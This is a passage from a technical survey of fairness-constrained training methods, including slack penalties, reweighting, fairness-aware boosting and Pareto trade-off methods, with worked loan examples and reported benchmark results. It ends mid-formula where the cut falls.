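Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give every training example its own limit, multiplier and slack. They penalize slack quadratically and use an augmented Lagrangian, which lets them eliminate u. They test the method by fine-tuning small language models. In one test, the model should refuse harmful requests while staying close to a helpful reference model. With strict limits on each example, an automatic judge rated 96% of the model's responses to a set of safety prompts as harmless. Allowing slack lowered the share to 77% at β = 20 and 60% at β = 10, but kept the model closer to the reference.

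This directly shows how lowering the penalty on slack can affect a requirement. It doesn't carry over easily to group fairness, because an approval rate describes a whole group, and no single applicant can meet or violate a requirement on it. The method would be better suited to limits on how much a prediction changes when only the recorded gender or race changes, since each limit applies to a single person.

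### Does automatic loosening hide a policy choice?

A bank could announce a limit of 0.05, deploy a model with a gap of 0.10, and attribute the difference to its algorithm. Ramirez and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalty coefficients.

The reply is that β sets in advance how much accuracy must improve to justify loosening the requirements. With β = 10, the bank accepts a slack of u only if the last 0.01 of it raises accuracy by about 10u percentage points, which is half a point at a slack of 0.05. Outsiders can dispute that trade-off and check the final slack against it. When the original requirements are infeasible, somebody has to loosen them anyway, and a rule fixed before training is easier to audit than a change an engineer makes after seeing the results.

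The reply is only partly convincing. People can learn from a published β how heavily a wider gap is penalized, but not what gap they will get, which was 0.10 on one curved frontier and 0.125 on the steeper one. In a real run, the penalty is also measured in training loss, which few outsiders could translate into loans. The form of the penalty matters as well as its size, as the federated tests showed.

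A cap on the slack would answer much of the objection. If the bank allowed at most 0.03 of slack, it would stop at a gap of 0.08 with 94% accuracy, and the public would know the worst permitted gap beforehand. The cap could make the problem infeasible again, but the bank would then see the multiplier growing and know that people have to decide which requirement to give up.

### Schedules that follow the clock

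Methods that change the fairness weight on a preset schedule belong in a separate category because the changes depend on the number of training steps, not on the measured gap. For example, a schedule that raises the weight after 50 epochs does so whether the gap is then 0.20 or 0.01.

The simplest schedule introduces the fairness term late. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) defines a training objective with an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, and at 0 the objective measures only whether similar people get similar predictions. A late introduction would start the weight at 1 and lower it after a set number of epochs. The argument for waiting is that an untrained model's predictions are close to random, so its fairness gap contains little useful information, and a strong early push for fairness may keep the model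 from learning the task.

On the bank's curved frontier, a coefficient of 0.75 leads to a gap of 0.05 whether the bank applies it from the first step or the hundredth, provided that training continues long enough afterwards. When the problem is not convex, timing can decide the result, and waiting can make it worse. In the cosine example, with a coefficient of 1.5 applied throughout and a start at x = 0.5, gradient descent moves to x = 0, where the stand-in for the gap is zero. If the coefficient is instead zero at first and rises to 1.5 only later, x first moves close to π/2, where the stand-in is almost 1. The penalty is too weak there to pull x back, so the model stays at the unfair end.

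Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *F2STNet*, use a gradual version in federated forecasting of traffic, metro passengers and air quality. After each round, a server averages the clients' models, giving more weight to clients whose validation loss is above average. The strength of this adjustment in round t is

s_t = min(0.2, 0.03 + 0.005t)

The weights depend on measured losses, but the strength of the adjustment follows a fixed schedule that reaches its maximum after 34 rounds. Among clients with equal amounts of data, one whose loss is 50% above average gets 1.5% extra weight at first and 10% extra at the end. The aim is similar performance across clients, and Zhang and colleagues state that they do not claim demographic parity.

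On traffic data from California, the worst client's error was 30.4, compared with 33.2 for ordinary averaging, and the standard deviation of errors across clients fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Errors rose when Zhang and colleagues removed the fairness component. This does not isolate the effect of the schedule, because replacing the component with ordinary averaging removes both the schedule and the extra weight for poorly performing clients.

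In a more relevant comparison, on the traffic data with very uneven clients, the rising schedule gives a lower error for the worst client than either a fixed strength or a simpler schedule. But the settings Zhang and colleagues use are the ones that did best in a search on the same dataset and measure, which favours the rising schedule unless the alternatives were searched as thoroughly. A clean test would tune a constant strength in the same way and include a run held at the schedule's final value of 0.2 throughout. It would also include a version that adjusts the strength to the measured differences between clients, to show whether a preset schedule works better than responding to the gap.

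## Reweighting groups and examples during training

Engineers can also reduce a gap by making some people count for more in the training loss. The oldest version fixes the weights before training. In a method by Kamiran and Calders, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) examine in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, each person gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

where P is a share of the training data. In the loan example, repayers in A make up 30% of the data but would make up 25% if repayment were unrelated to group, so each gets a weight of 0.83, as does each defaulter in B. Repayers in B and defaulters in A get 1.25. Adaptive methods instead change the weights during training, according to how well the current model serves each group.

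### When a weight is a multiplier

Suppose groups A and B make up shares p_A and p_B of the data, with average losses L_A and L_B, and the bank wants L_B to exceed L_A by at most ε. The Lagrangian is

p_A L_A + p_B L_B + λ(L_B − L_A − ε) = (p_A − λ)L_A + (p_B + λ)L_B − λε

Since −λε does not depend on the model, a multiplier of λ has the same effect as moving λ of the total weight from A to B. With 900 applicants in A, 100 in B and λ = 0.2, the weights go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. Each applicant in B then counts 3 times as much as before, and each applicant in A counts 0.78 times as much.

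Limits on approval rates work similarly, but the weights also depend on the label. In the cost table for the reductions approach, the penalty for a wrong decision about a repayer in A or a defaulter in B is 1 − 2λ higher than for the right one. For the other applicants, it is 1 + 2λ higher.

The two approaches differ once λ exceeds 0.5. The weight on repayers in A is then negative, so refusing them improves the training objective. Most reweighting methods allow only non-negative weights, which cannot reward such refusals. These weights can only change which errors a model makes when it cannot avoid them all, so the bank's perfect model remains optimal and keeps its demographic parity gap of 0.20.

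In the formula above, the constraint level ε affects only the update of λ, by determining when the weight stops moving towards B. Many reweighting methods differ in having no ε, and either aim for a gap of zero or have no fairness measure in their objective. Some also give different weights to people in the same group, which a multiplier on a difference between group averages cannot do.

### Changing each group's share of a batch

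*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) changes how often training draws examples from each group. If a group supplies 30% of the examples in the average batch, its average loss has a weight of 0.3, so the loss function doesn't need to change.

For equal opportunity, the method adjusts the shares of the two groups' positive examples. Let s be B's share and f and g the current losses on B's and A's positive examples. After each pass through the data,

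s ← s − α × sign(g − f)

and A's share changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses 10% of repayers in A and 25% of those in B. With α = 0.01 and batches of 200, the next batches contain on average 42 repayers from B instead of 40, and 58 from A instead of 60. The number of defaulters stays at 100.

Each update uses only the sign of the difference, so a gap of 0.15 and a gap of 0.01 move the shares equally far. Roh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, s moves α closer to the best value with each update and then stays within α of it. The proof assumes that there is only one gap and that the model is fully optimized for the current shares. With several gaps, as in equalized odds, the method adjusts only the shares for the largest gap, and the proof no longer applies. With many groups, the method compares each group only with its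 neighbours in a list, so if each of five groups is within 0.02 of the next, the first and last can still differ by 0.08.

Roh and colleagues ran logistic regression with ten random seeds on synthetic data, COMPAS and Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They measured the largest distance between a group's rate and the overall rate, which for two groups is between half the gap and the whole gap:

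| Method | COMPAS: equal opportunity | COMPAS: parity | Adult: equal opportunity | Adult: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.239 | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0.125 |
| Fixed weights | 0.137 | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
| Adversarial training | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| FairBatch | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The fixed weights are those of Kamiran and Calders, which are meant to make decisions independent of group. On Adult, they more than halved the demographic parity measure but more than doubled the equal opportunity measure. FairBatch adjusts to whichever measure the engineer chooses. Its accuracy on COMPAS was 68.1% for both measures, the same as without a fairness method. On Adult, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.4% for equal opportunity and to 82.3% for demographic parity. On the synthetic data, accuracy fell much more for demographic parity, from 88.5% to 79.4%.

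The method also works on models that have already been trained. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned an image network to predict age from photographs of faces, with race as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds measure fell from 0.311 to 0.220 without loss of accuracy. Shrinking every group to the size of the smallest lowered the measure to 0.139 but made the network less accurate.

The bank could not specify a gap of 0.05 in FairBatch. Roh and colleagues chose α by cross-validation, looking for high accuracy with a small fairness violation, so the resulting trade-off depends partly on how an engineer weighs accuracy against fairness.

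### Group weights with a tolerance

*FairGrad* (2022) derives its group weights directly from the Lagrangian and can include a constraint level. For equal error rates, let F_k be the overall error minus the error in group k, so that F_k is negative for a group that the model serves worse than average. Each group has two multipliers, one for each side of the permitted range:

λ⁺_k ← max(0, λ⁺_k + η × (F_k − ε))

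λ⁻_k ← max(0, λ⁻_k + η × (−F_k − ε))

With λ_k = λ⁺_k − λ⁻_k, the weight on group k's average loss is

w_k = p_k × (1 + Σλ_j) − λ_k

If groups A and B are the same size and have errors of 10% and 20%, F is 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. With ε = 0.01, η = 1 and multipliers starting at zero, λ_A becomes 0.04 and λ_B becomes −0.04, which gives weights of 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B. If the next model has errors of 14.6% and 15.4%, both groups are within the tolerance, and the weights move back towards 0.5, to 0.466 and 0.534. FairBatch would have taken another full step towards B. Since ε limits each group's distance from the average, the gap between these two groups can be as large as 0.02.

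*FairGrad* also allows negative weights, and proves that equal error rates sometimes require them. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% in group A and 15% in group B, while another has 20% in both. With non-negative weights, the first model has the lower weighted error because it is better for both groups. If the weights sum to 1, the second model has the lower weighted error only when B's weight is above 2 and A's is below −1. Mistakes on A then reduce the training loss. *FairGrad* connects this with levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

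The experiments covered tabular data, text and images, and the comparison on the Adult dataset included FairBatch. The paper describes the method as easy to implement and competitive with standard alternatives, which is a weaker claim than improving the fairness-accuracy frontier.

### Weighting the hardest examples

Within a group, some people are easy to classify and others are close to the decision boundary. Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, give more weight to the people whom the current model is likeliest to misclassify, while holding each group's total weight at c, the size of the largest group. If l_i is person i's loss, the weights in each group solve

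maximize Σ w_i l_i − α Σ w_i², subject to Σ w_i = c and w_i ≥ 0

Without the squared term, the person with the largest loss would get all the weight. With it, the solution is

w_i = max(0, (l_i − τ)/(2α))

where τ is whatever cut-off makes the weights sum to c. For example, if a group has four people and the largest group has eight, c = 8:

| Loss | Weight at α = 0.125 | Weight at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
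| 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.54 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.14 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.59 |

The algorithm first trains with equal weights, then alternates between updating the weights and training the model until the weights stop changing. The objective has no term for the fairness gap. Chai and Wang prove that the weighted loss is an upper bound on the equalized odds gap, up to a constant, but this is a weak guarantee, since any model that makes few mistakes in every group must have a small gap.

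They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and German, a set of 1,000 credit records, using five random splits of each. Besides plain logistic regression, the comparisons included balancing the groups by weighting or resampling, an earlier adaptive method by Krasanakis and others, a covariance constraint, and separate thresholds set after training. Some of the results, with gaps in percentage points, were:

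| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | True positive gap | True negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Plain | 84.1% | 18.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 |
| Adult | Separate thresholds | 82.2% | 13.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Adult | Adaptive weights | 82.4% | 17.1 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| COMPAS | Plain | 65.2% | 22.3 | 21.1 | 17.4 |
| COMPAS | Separate thresholds | 63.4% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| COMPAS | Adaptive weights | 63.4% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
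| German | Plain | 71.6% | 14.2 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| German | Separate thresholds | 70.6% | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| German | Adaptive weights | 70.6% | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

On Adult, adaptive weights nearly closed the true positive gap but barely changed the other two gaps. On COMPAS, they did about as well as separate thresholds, which are much simpler. The German results are hard to interpret because 70% of the records have the same label. A classifier that predicts that label for everyone is 70% accurate and has no gap, so a method can look good on this dataset by predicting the same label for nearly everyone.

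### Boosting with fairness costs

Boosting suits reweighting because it already changes the weights in every round. AdaBoost, the classic version, trains a sequence of weak learners, often decision stumps that test a single feature of each person. After each round, it raises the weights of the people the latest learner misclassified. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the learners.

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019), in *AdaFair*, add a fairness cost u to this update:

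w_i ← w_i × exp(a × confidence_i × [i is misclassified]) × (1 + u_i) / Z

Here a is the learner's voting weight, the square bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the weights sum to 1. In the disadvantaged group, the term u equals the current gap in false negative rates for misclassified positives and the current gap in false positive rates for misclassified negatives. It is 0 for everyone else. If a learner has a 30% error rate and full confidence, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified person by 1.53 before normalizing. With a false negative gap of 0.15, AdaFair multiplies the weight of a wrongly refused repayer in B by 1.76.

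AdaFair measures the fairness gap on the whole ensemble built so far. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used only the latest learner's gap, the adjustments to the example weights fluctuated from round to round, and the final equalized odds gap was 52 percentage points larger on Adult and 15 larger on COMPAS. They calculate the equalized odds gap by adding the two error-rate gaps, so its maximum is 200 points. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) extends the method to demographic parity and equal opportunity.

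The main experiments used 200 rounds and ten random splits of Adult, COMPAS, a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and KDD Census, a larger income dataset with only 6% positive labels. On KDD Census, AdaFair and the earlier method by Krasanakis and others both had a gap of 2 points, compared with 28 for AdaBoost. But AdaFair identified more than 80% of the high earners in each group, while the earlier method identified fewer than 20%. On COMPAS, where the labels are nearly balanced, the methods differed little.

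Part of this advantage comes from how AdaFair chooses the number of learners to keep after training. It picks the number that minimizes the gap plus the balanced error, which gives positives and negatives equal weight however rare the positives are. On the marketing data, using balanced instead of ordinary error raised the true positive rates by 56 points, more than AdaFair's 33-point lead over the nearest fairness method. On KDD Census it raised them by only 20 points, so balanced error explains much less of the lead there.

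### Projected boosting

AdaFair's fairness costs break the proof that AdaBoost's training error falls quickly. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, preserve the proof by using two sets of weights. In each round, their method

1. computes AdaBoost's usual weights, q
2. finds the closest weights w for which the total weights on the two groups' positive examples differ by at most ε
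3. trains the next weak learner on w
4. sets that learner's vote from its error under q.

Suppose q puts 0.40 of the weight on repayers in A, 0.10 on repayers in B and 0.50 on defaulters. With ε = 0.10, the new weights are 0.275, 0.175 and 0.549. This ε limits a difference in training weights, so it differs from the constraint level used elsewhere. Asiaee and Aryan stress that their constraint does not guarantee a fair classifier and that whether it helps is an empirical question.

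The proven guarantee concerns accuracy. A weak learner's edge is how far its error is below 50%. Moving from w to q can reduce the edge by at most δ = √(KL/2), where KL measures how far w is from q. In this example δ is 0.15, so a learner with 30% error under w has at most about 45% under q. If the edge stays above δ in every round, the upper bound on training error shrinks exponentially.

Asiaee and Aryan compared the method with AdaBoost, the fixed weights of Kamiran and Calders, and the reductions approach, over ten random splits. The gaps are for equal opportunity:

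| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | German: accuracy | German: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 85.4% | 0.185 | 74.5% | 0.097 | 66.9% | 0.188 |
| Fixed weights | 85.3% | 0.115 | 74.9% | 0.057 | 66.2% | 0.179 |
| Projected, ε = 0.25 | 81.1% | 0.043 | 73.3% | 0.046 | 66.9% | 0.188 |
| Projected, ε = 0.10 | 80.4% | 0.029 | 73.5% | 0.063 | 66.0% | 0.169 |
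| Reductions | 76.1% | 0.000 | 70.0% | 0.000 | 58.6% | 0.050 |

On Adult, the gap fell sharply, but accuracy also fell by four to five points. On German, tightening ε made the gap larger, though the difference is well within the variation between splits. On COMPAS, the weights already met the looser limit, so the method was identical to AdaBoost. Asiaee and Aryan suggest that COMPAS has more balanced groups, which leaves less to correct, and that its useful features may be harder to separate from race.

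Early stopping might also explain the Adult result. Projected boosting stops when a new learner is no better than chance under q, which happened after ten rounds at ε = 0.25 and about five at ε = 0.10, while AdaBoost ran for 100. An ensemble of five or ten stumps is a cruder classifier and might have a smaller gap even without the projection. Stopping AdaBoost after ten rounds would test this.

The theory does not explain the Adult run either. The average edge under w was 0.133 and the average δ was 0.326, so the theorem's condition failed and the bound allowed learners worse than chance, but the actual loss of edge was only 0.002. The reductions baseline is also suspect, because its accuracies of 76.1% on Adult and 70.0% on German are the same as those of a classifier that gives everyone the more common label.

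### Equal groups or a better worst-off group

All these methods give more weight to a group that the model serves badly, but their goals can differ. Of the two models above, one has error rates of 10% and 15%, and the other has 20% in both groups. Equalizing error rates favors the second model, while minimizing the highest group error favors the first, which leaves group B better off.

In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy and colleagues (2022) pursue the second goal by updating the model at each step on an example from the group that is currently worst off. They prove that this method converges for convex problems such as logistic regression. Because it only adds weight, it never rewards mistakes about anyone. But it can leave a gap between groups indefinitely if closing it would not help the worst-off group.

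*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) adapts non-negative group weights to a chosen fairness measure and treats the min-max approach as a competing method. When every group's weight is positive and training finds the true minimum, no other model can be better for one group without being worse for another. This rules out making a group worse off just to equalise outcomes, but it also makes some equal outcomes unreachable.

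Ionescu and colleagues studied who is harmed by equalizing groups with fixed weights. In one of their simulated settings, 20% of patients belonged to a minority in which 13.5% had a condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy and the gap would not have noticed the harm. The pattern held for six types of classifier.

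### A small group with noisy labels

Suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants in B have the wrong label, while all 900 in A have the right one. A model that classifies everyone correctly would have a recorded error of zero in A and 20% in B. An adaptive method would treat this gap as unfairness and keep moving weight to B. In a batch of 200, B initially supplies 20 examples, four of them mislabelled. If B's share rises to half, the batch contains 20 wrong labels, and a flexible model may start to memorize them.

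Group A can also suffer. Suppose random label flips make 20% the lowest recorded error any model can reach in B. A method that equalizes recorded errors must then raise A's error to 20%, which helps neither group. Min-max training does not require this, but keeping A's error below 20% does not improve its objective. *FairGrad* warns about groups with few samples, but label noise would make the measured gap misleading even if B were large.

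Weighting the hardest examples can make matters worse, because wrong labels look hard. If the model gives every applicant's true label a probability of 0.9, the log loss is 0.11 for a correct label and 2.30 for a wrong one. Under Chai and Wang's rule with c = 900, the weights in B are:

| α | Each correct label | Each wrong label | Wrong labels' share of B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 22% |
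| 0.1 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 45 | 100% |

Chai and Wang nevertheless found their method more robust to label noise than the alternatives on all three classification datasets. They split the wrong labels equally between the larger and smaller group, so the smaller group had a higher noise rate. The method was probably robust because they searched for α between 1 and 20. In that range, no example's weight falls to zero unless its group's average loss exceeds 2, and even random guessing has a log loss of only 0.69. The emphasis on hard examples was therefore mild, and most of the extra weight on a small group came from the group's fixed total weight.

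Errors that are all in the same direction can have the opposite effect. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may record less often in minority groups because they screen and treat those patients less. The condition then looks rarer in those groups than it is, and reweighting raises their predicted risk, which partly makes up for the missing diagnoses. If the records are accurate and the condition really is more common in those groups, the same method makes the model miss more cases.

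Another option is to give less weight to examples whose labels look wrong. Methods that favour hard examples tend to assume that labels are correct, as Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) point out in *LiLAW*. *LiLAW* bases each example's weight on the probability the model gives to the recorded label and the highest probability it gives to any label. Three parameters control the emphasis on easy, moderate and hard examples, and training adjusts them on validation batches that may also contain errors. With all three parameters at 1, their lowest permitted value, an example gets a weight of 2 if the model gives its recorded label the highest probability, and 1.73 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.1 and another label 0.9. Moturu and colleagues report improved fairness on the Adult dataset.

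But a model trained mostly on A may also mispredict correctly labeled examples in B, if repayment there depends on different features. Reducing the weight of those examples would make the model learn even less about B. The bank would have to check some of the records by hand to tell a wrong label from an unusual applicant.

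## Training for many trade-offs at once

The methods described so far produce one model, or one mixture of models, at one point on the frontier. A bank would have to repeat the training for each gap it wanted to compare. Other methods are designed to cover many points at once, either by collecting a set of models during one run or by training a single model that the bank can adjust afterwards.

### Combining two gradients

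Multiple-gradient descent, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2012, keeps accuracy and fairness as two separate losses. Each loss has a gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Call the gradient of the accuracy loss g₁ and that of the fairness loss g₂. At every step, the method finds the weight α, between 0 and 1, that makes this combination as short as possible:

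d = α × g₁ + (1 − α) × g₂

It then moves the parameters a small distance in the direction −d.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The losses conflict, because lowering the first parameter reduces the accuracy loss but increases the fairness loss. The shortest combination has α = 0.4:

d = 0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6)

The dot product of d with each gradient is the rate at which that loss falls. The rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 for accuracy and 0.2 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 for fairness, so a step size of 0.1 lowers both losses by about 0.04. With the same step size, following g₁ alone would lower the accuracy loss by 0.4 but raise the fairness loss by 0.2. A fixed α would lower both losses here only if it were between 1/3 and 1/2, and that range changes from step to step.

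As long as d is not zero, a small enough step lowers both losses. If g₂ were (−1, 0), the two gradients would point in opposite directions, α = 1/3 would make d zero, and training would stop. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, call such a point Pareto stationary, meaning that no direction improves both losses. A neural network can reach such a point even when it is well short of the frontier.

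The rule does not determine which point training reaches. Suppose the bank starts from a model with 94% accuracy and a gap of 0.15. If neither measure may get worse, training can end anywhere on the straight frontier between a gap of 0.08 with 94% accuracy and a gap of 0.15 with 97.5% accuracy. In the cosine example, increasing x always lowers the error and raises the stand-in for the gap, so every x between 0 and π/2 is stationary and the method never leaves its starting point. It can therefore stop at points that no fixed penalty coefficient selects, but only if it starts there.

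### Building a list of models

Training usually estimates gradients from random batches, so several runs from the same starting point can end at different models. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (Liu and Vicente, 2020) uses this randomness to trace the frontier. Its algorithm starts with five random models and runs the two-gradient method from each one and from slightly altered copies. It then deletes every model that another one dominates, thins out crowded stretches of the frontier, and repeats with the remaining models. It stops when its list of models exceeds 1,500 or a run exceeds 1,000 steps.

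Liu and Vicente compared their method with solving a constrained problem at a series of constraint levels, using linear classifiers on 20 synthetic datasets of 2,000 examples each. Their method spread its models more evenly along the frontier and took less computing time. After they removed the 70% to 80% of the constrained method's models that other models dominated, the rest did slightly better on a measure of how often one method's points dominate the other's. Exact solutions to this convex problem should not dominate each other, so the solver had probably often stopped early.

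On the Adult dataset, closing the demographic parity gap between men and women lowered test accuracy by about two percentage points. The method also accepts more than two losses. When Liu and Vicente added a third loss for race, they found no conflict between the two fairness goals on this dataset.

Even the fairest models on the list can have a sizeable gap between groups, because the fairness loss is a surrogate based on covariance. On COMPAS, the most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of white ones. With a covariance of zero, the rates were 28% and 23%. Liu and Vicente suggest that the sample was too small to estimate the covariance well. But they trained and tested on the same data, so it is more likely that the surrogate is too sensitive to examples far from the decision boundary.

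### Steering with preference vectors

A preference vector specifies which part of the frontier training should aim for. In Du and colleagues' version, it gives the desired ratio of the fairness loss to the accuracy loss. The vector (2, 1) allows the fairness loss to be twice as large as the accuracy loss, so it favours accuracy. If the bank uses its gap and its error rate as the two losses, each vector corresponds to one point on the straight frontier:

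| Vector (fairness, accuracy) | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.10 | 95% |
| (1, 1) | 0.067 | 93.3% |
| (2, 3) | 0.05 | 92.5% |
| (1, 2) | 0.04 | 92% |

On a plot of gap against error, a preference vector is a ray from the origin, and the target is the point where the ray meets the frontier. Where the frontier bulges away from the origin, a ray can reach points that a weighted sum misses. But a preference vector does not set a fairness level. If closing the gap reduced accuracy by twice as much, the vector (2, 3) would lead to a gap of 0.08 instead of 0.05.

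*Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier ways of using such vectors. Pareto multi-task learning (PMTL) divides the plot into cones and looks for a solution in each, which takes more computation as the number of cones grows. Exact Pareto optimal search (EPO) looks for solutions close to each ray.

Du and colleagues' method, Controllable Pareto Trade-off (CPT), has two stages. While the ratio of the losses is far from the vector, it follows only the gradient of whichever loss is too large. Once the ratio is close, it adds a third loss that measures the remaining distance from the vector and finds the shortest combination of all three gradients.

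Random batches are a particular problem for the fairness gradient. If a group makes up 2% of the data, more than half of all 32-person batches will contain nobody from it. CPT therefore replaces each gradient with a running average, as νPI does with violations. With a weight of β = 0.8 on the old average, about half of the new average comes from the latest three batches. CPT also ignores the gradients of parameters with small values and leaves those parameters unchanged. Otherwise, in a model with millions of parameters, noise from the many unimportant ones could determine how CPT combines the gradients.

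The running average is meant to reduce noise, but its β setting also affects the balance between fairness and accuracy. When Du and colleagues raised β for the fairness gradient from 0.80 to 0.88 without changing the vector, the fairness loss fell and the accuracy loss rose.

### What the vectors achieved

Du and colleagues tested six vectors on two text tasks, with four random seeds. One task was to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, with race as the sensitive attribute. The other was to identify which of five medical occupations a biography in the BiasBios dataset describes, with gender as the sensitive attribute. On the training data, plain multiple-gradient descent reached the same solution from every starting point, and PMTL's solutions clustered in two regions. EPO did not follow the vectors that favoured fairness, while CPT followed all six closely.

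The test results below compare CPT with a weighted sum of the two losses. Each cell gives accuracy and then a gap in percentage points, which is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's true and false positive rates and the overall rates.

| Vector | Jigsaw: weighted sum | Jigsaw: CPT | BiasBios: weighted sum | BiasBios: CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 74.8%, 7.40 | 73.2%, 7.86 | 91.2%, 9.32 | 88.0%, 7.85 |
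| (3, 2) | 74.4%, 6.70 | 72.5%, 5.28 | 91.2%, 8.90 | 87.0%, 7.75 |
| (1, 1) | 74.4%, 5.86 | 72.1%, 3.47 | 91.1%, 8.68 | 85.3%, 7.84 |
| (2, 3) | 74.2%, 5.13 | 71.4%, 2.81 | 90.9%, 7.89 | 83.4%, 7.47 |
| (1, 2) | 74.1%, 5.14 | 70.8%, 2.58 | 90.8%, 7.57 | 81.0%, 6.95 |
| (1, 3) | 50.8%, 0.11 | 69.8%, 2.55 | 90.6%, 7.38 | 75.8%, 4.25 |

On Jigsaw, CPT produced four usable models with gaps between 2.5 and 3.5, a part of the frontier that the weighted sum skipped. The weighted sum went from a gap of 5.14 at its second-to-last setting to a nearly random classifier at its last. Trying a few more weights between those two settings might have produced models in that range.

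On BiasBios, CPT covered a wider range than the weighted sum, but at a much lower accuracy. The weighted sum's last model, with 90.6% accuracy and a gap of 7.38, dominates the first four of CPT's six models. Du and colleagues still give CPT a much higher overall score, 0.54 against 0.29, but they calculate the score from losses instead of accuracy and chose a reference point that favours fairness. Here CPT was much better at following a preference closely than at achieving a good trade-off.

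### A network that generates another network

All these methods still train a separate model for each trade-off. A hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of another network, can avoid this. It can take a preference α between 0 and 1 as input, so an engineer can change α and get a new classifier without retraining.

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, applied this to BERT, a language model, changing only its final classification layer. Setting α = 1 optimizes only accuracy, and α = 0 only fairness. One of their datasets contains 24,783 tweets, which another model had classified as African American or Standard American English. Fairness here meant equal accuracy on the two groups of tweets. Ordinary training gave 88.8% accuracy overall, with a difference of 5.9 percentage points between the groups. Lowering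 α reduced both this difference and the overall accuracy.

The fairness loss is the squared difference between the groups' average losses, with weights that balance toxic and non-toxic tweets. Minimizing it need not minimize the difference in accuracy, although Gupta and colleagues state that it does. Suppose toxic and non-toxic tweets are equally common in both groups. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 for every tweet in one group, its accuracy there is 100% and its average loss is 0.51. In the other group, it could give the correct label a probability of 0.9 for 82% of tweets and 0.1 for the rest, for nearly the same average loss but only 82% accuracy.

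The hypernetwork saved a modest amount of time, taking 260 minutes for five trade-offs, while training BERT separately for each would take about 500. Training BERT took 100 of the 260 minutes, learning the range of trade-offs took 60, and extracting the five classifiers took 20 each. Each extra trade-off takes 20 minutes instead of 100, so at these rates the hypernetwork saves time only with three or more trade-offs and can never be more than five times as fast as separate training.

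### A line between two models

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, use a simpler construction, which they call YODO. They train two complete sets of weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and define a model for every α between 0 and 1:

θ = (1 − α) × ω₁ + α × ω₂

For each batch, training draws α at random, builds the corresponding model and lowers

loss(θ) + α × gap(θ)

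where the gap is the difference in average scores between groups. By the chain rule, ω₁ receives a share 1 − α of the gradient and ω₂ receives a share α. A batch with α = 0.1 therefore mostly changes the accurate end, and one with α = 0.9 mostly changes the fair end. A further term discourages the two sets of weights from becoming similar. After training, the user picks α, mixes the weights once and runs an ordinary model.

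The fairness weight changes randomly with every batch rather than in response to the measured gap. Each α is also a fixed penalty coefficient, so the objective has the same difficulty with non-convex frontiers. The fair end of the line corresponds to a coefficient of 1, which may not bring the gap close to zero. Han and colleagues tried raising the coefficient at that end to as much as 5, which reduced the gap further but raised the error above the highest error on the original line.

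Training YODO uses twice as much memory as training one ordinary model and took 36% longer on average across four tabular datasets. The paper's abstract gives a total of 3.53 seconds for 100 trade-offs on a census employment task, compared with 425 seconds for 100 separate models, but these figures appear to be swapped. The paper's timing table lists 3.53 seconds for one ordinary model and 4.25 seconds for YODO, so the comparison should be 4.25 seconds for YODO against 353 for the separate models, which would still make YODO about 83 times as fast.

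### One fairness weight per level

Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, train a recommender system with five fairness levels. All levels share one layer, and each also has its own small network, called an adapter, that adjusts the representation of a user. Another network, the adversary, tries to predict each user's gender from that representation, and the fairness loss rewards representations that make it fail. Level t has its own weight on this loss, λ_t, and training sets the next level's weight by

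λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × [1 − (F_t − F_{t+1})/F_t]

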